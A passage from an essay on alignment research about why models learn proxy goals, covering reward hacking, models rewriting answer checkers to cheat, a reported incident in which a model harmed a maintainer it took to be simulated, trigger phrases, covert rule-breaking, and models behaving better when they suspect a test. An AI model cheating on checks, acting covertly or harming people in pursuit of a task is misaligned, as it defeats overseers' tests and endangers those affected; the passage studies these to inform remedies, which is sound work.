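The reply shows that the outcome isn't guaranteed, but not which outcome is likely. That depends on what else the model understands. If a model can easily learn to pursue "write a correct program" because it already has the concept, it can easily learn to pursue "make the tests pass" for the same reason. Suppose the tests in 5 per cent of training tasks reject every correct program. A model that only writes correct programs earns reward in at most 95 per cent of tasks, while one that passes the tests by any means can earn it in all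 of them. Training will then favour the proxy, however well the model understands the target. If the tests are always right and cheating always fails, the two goals earn the same reward, and which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. The known-concept argument is strongest where the designer can reward the target accurately in situations that separate it from the proxy.

The experiments provide evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 is a very clear example of a model that can recognise harm without that recognition governing its behaviour. On the other hand, the work of Betley and colleagues suggests that training can strengthen a broad concept with surprisingly few examples. In their experiment the concept was something like "be a malicious assistant", and 6,000 pieces of bad code were enough to affect answers on unrelated subjects. A modest amount of well-chosen training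 might have a large effect if good concepts can spread as easily as bad ones, but the experiment does not show that they can.

Carlsmith also thinks that a model's motives can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster. A system trusted to run the world without correction would need almost perfect values, but one that follows instructions safely mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its users or escaping their control, in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but are still reliable enough for many uses.

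Carlsmith acknowledges that a model with long-term goals might look for the nearest plan its scruples allow. The AISI case shows how this can happen even on a short-term task. Mythos 5 may well have been averse to attacking real people, but that aversion did not protect the maintainer once the model had classified them as simulated. A rule against an action protects people only if the model applies it honestly, and a strong drive to complete the task can distort how the model interprets the action.

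According to Carlsmith, AI systems that have behaved badly so far have mostly pursued goals that people can understand, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and there have been no especially worrying cases of a model pursuing something truly strange. The AISI incident fits this pattern. The pattern makes the candidate list above more useful, since testers are more likely to think of proxies that make sense to them. However, a model with an understandable goal can still harm people who get in the way of its task.

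### Changing what training teaches

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is to fix the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the model could not cheat, the wider misconduct did not develop. But fixing the tests requires designers to find every loophole, and more capable models will find loopholes they missed.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, leaves the loophole open but changes what the model learns from using it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, and they could cheat by rewriting the program that checked the answer. In training, the prompt included an instruction that pointed to the loophole, and both models cheated almost 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction,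 the cheating almost disappeared.

*Countdown-Code* concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and had not become deeply ingrained. This is good news for ordinary use, but the models had still learned to cheat under certain conditions. A user might accidentally write something similar to the training instruction, or an attacker might do so deliberately, just as a trigger phrase brought out the bad behaviour in Betley and colleagues' model. Testers should therefore try variations of the instruction as well as leaving it out. The method also works only for misbehaviour that designers can anticipate, because they have to mention it in the prompt.

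*Shallow Beliefs* tested whether teaching a model in advance that reward hacking is compatible with being a good assistant gives the same benefit. It trained models on about 56,000 invented documents arguing for this view. One describes how researchers came to appreciate AI systems that find exploits, starting with a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment that follows from learning to cheat. One possible reason is that an instruction is in front of the model when it cheats, while a general belief from earlier reading may not affect what it does then. If so, the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did would have a similar explanation.

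Safety training can also cover more kinds of situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their model's misconduct in agent tasks persisted after safety training on conversations, but a more varied training mix reduced it. Varying the situations is the language-model counterpart of moving the coin. If a model will work for hours on difficult tasks, its training should include long tasks in which every permitted approach fails and the correct response is to stop and report the failure.

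Another approach is to teach the principles behind the desired behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to read a set of written principles against deception and covert action, and to reason from them before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from its training, the model's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This result is for the whole procedure, so it does not show how much the reasons contributed beyond the rules.

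Part of the improvement may also come from the model recognising tests. After training, it mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation. Schoen and colleagues showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and that the model misbehaved more when they made it less aware of the test. Anyone measuring a remedy should therefore check whether it has also made the model more likely to suspect a test, and should give good behaviour less weight when the model has recognised one.

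Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that bad behaviour still count when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models can be wrong about this. They cite a report by OpenAI that such statements appeared in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use.
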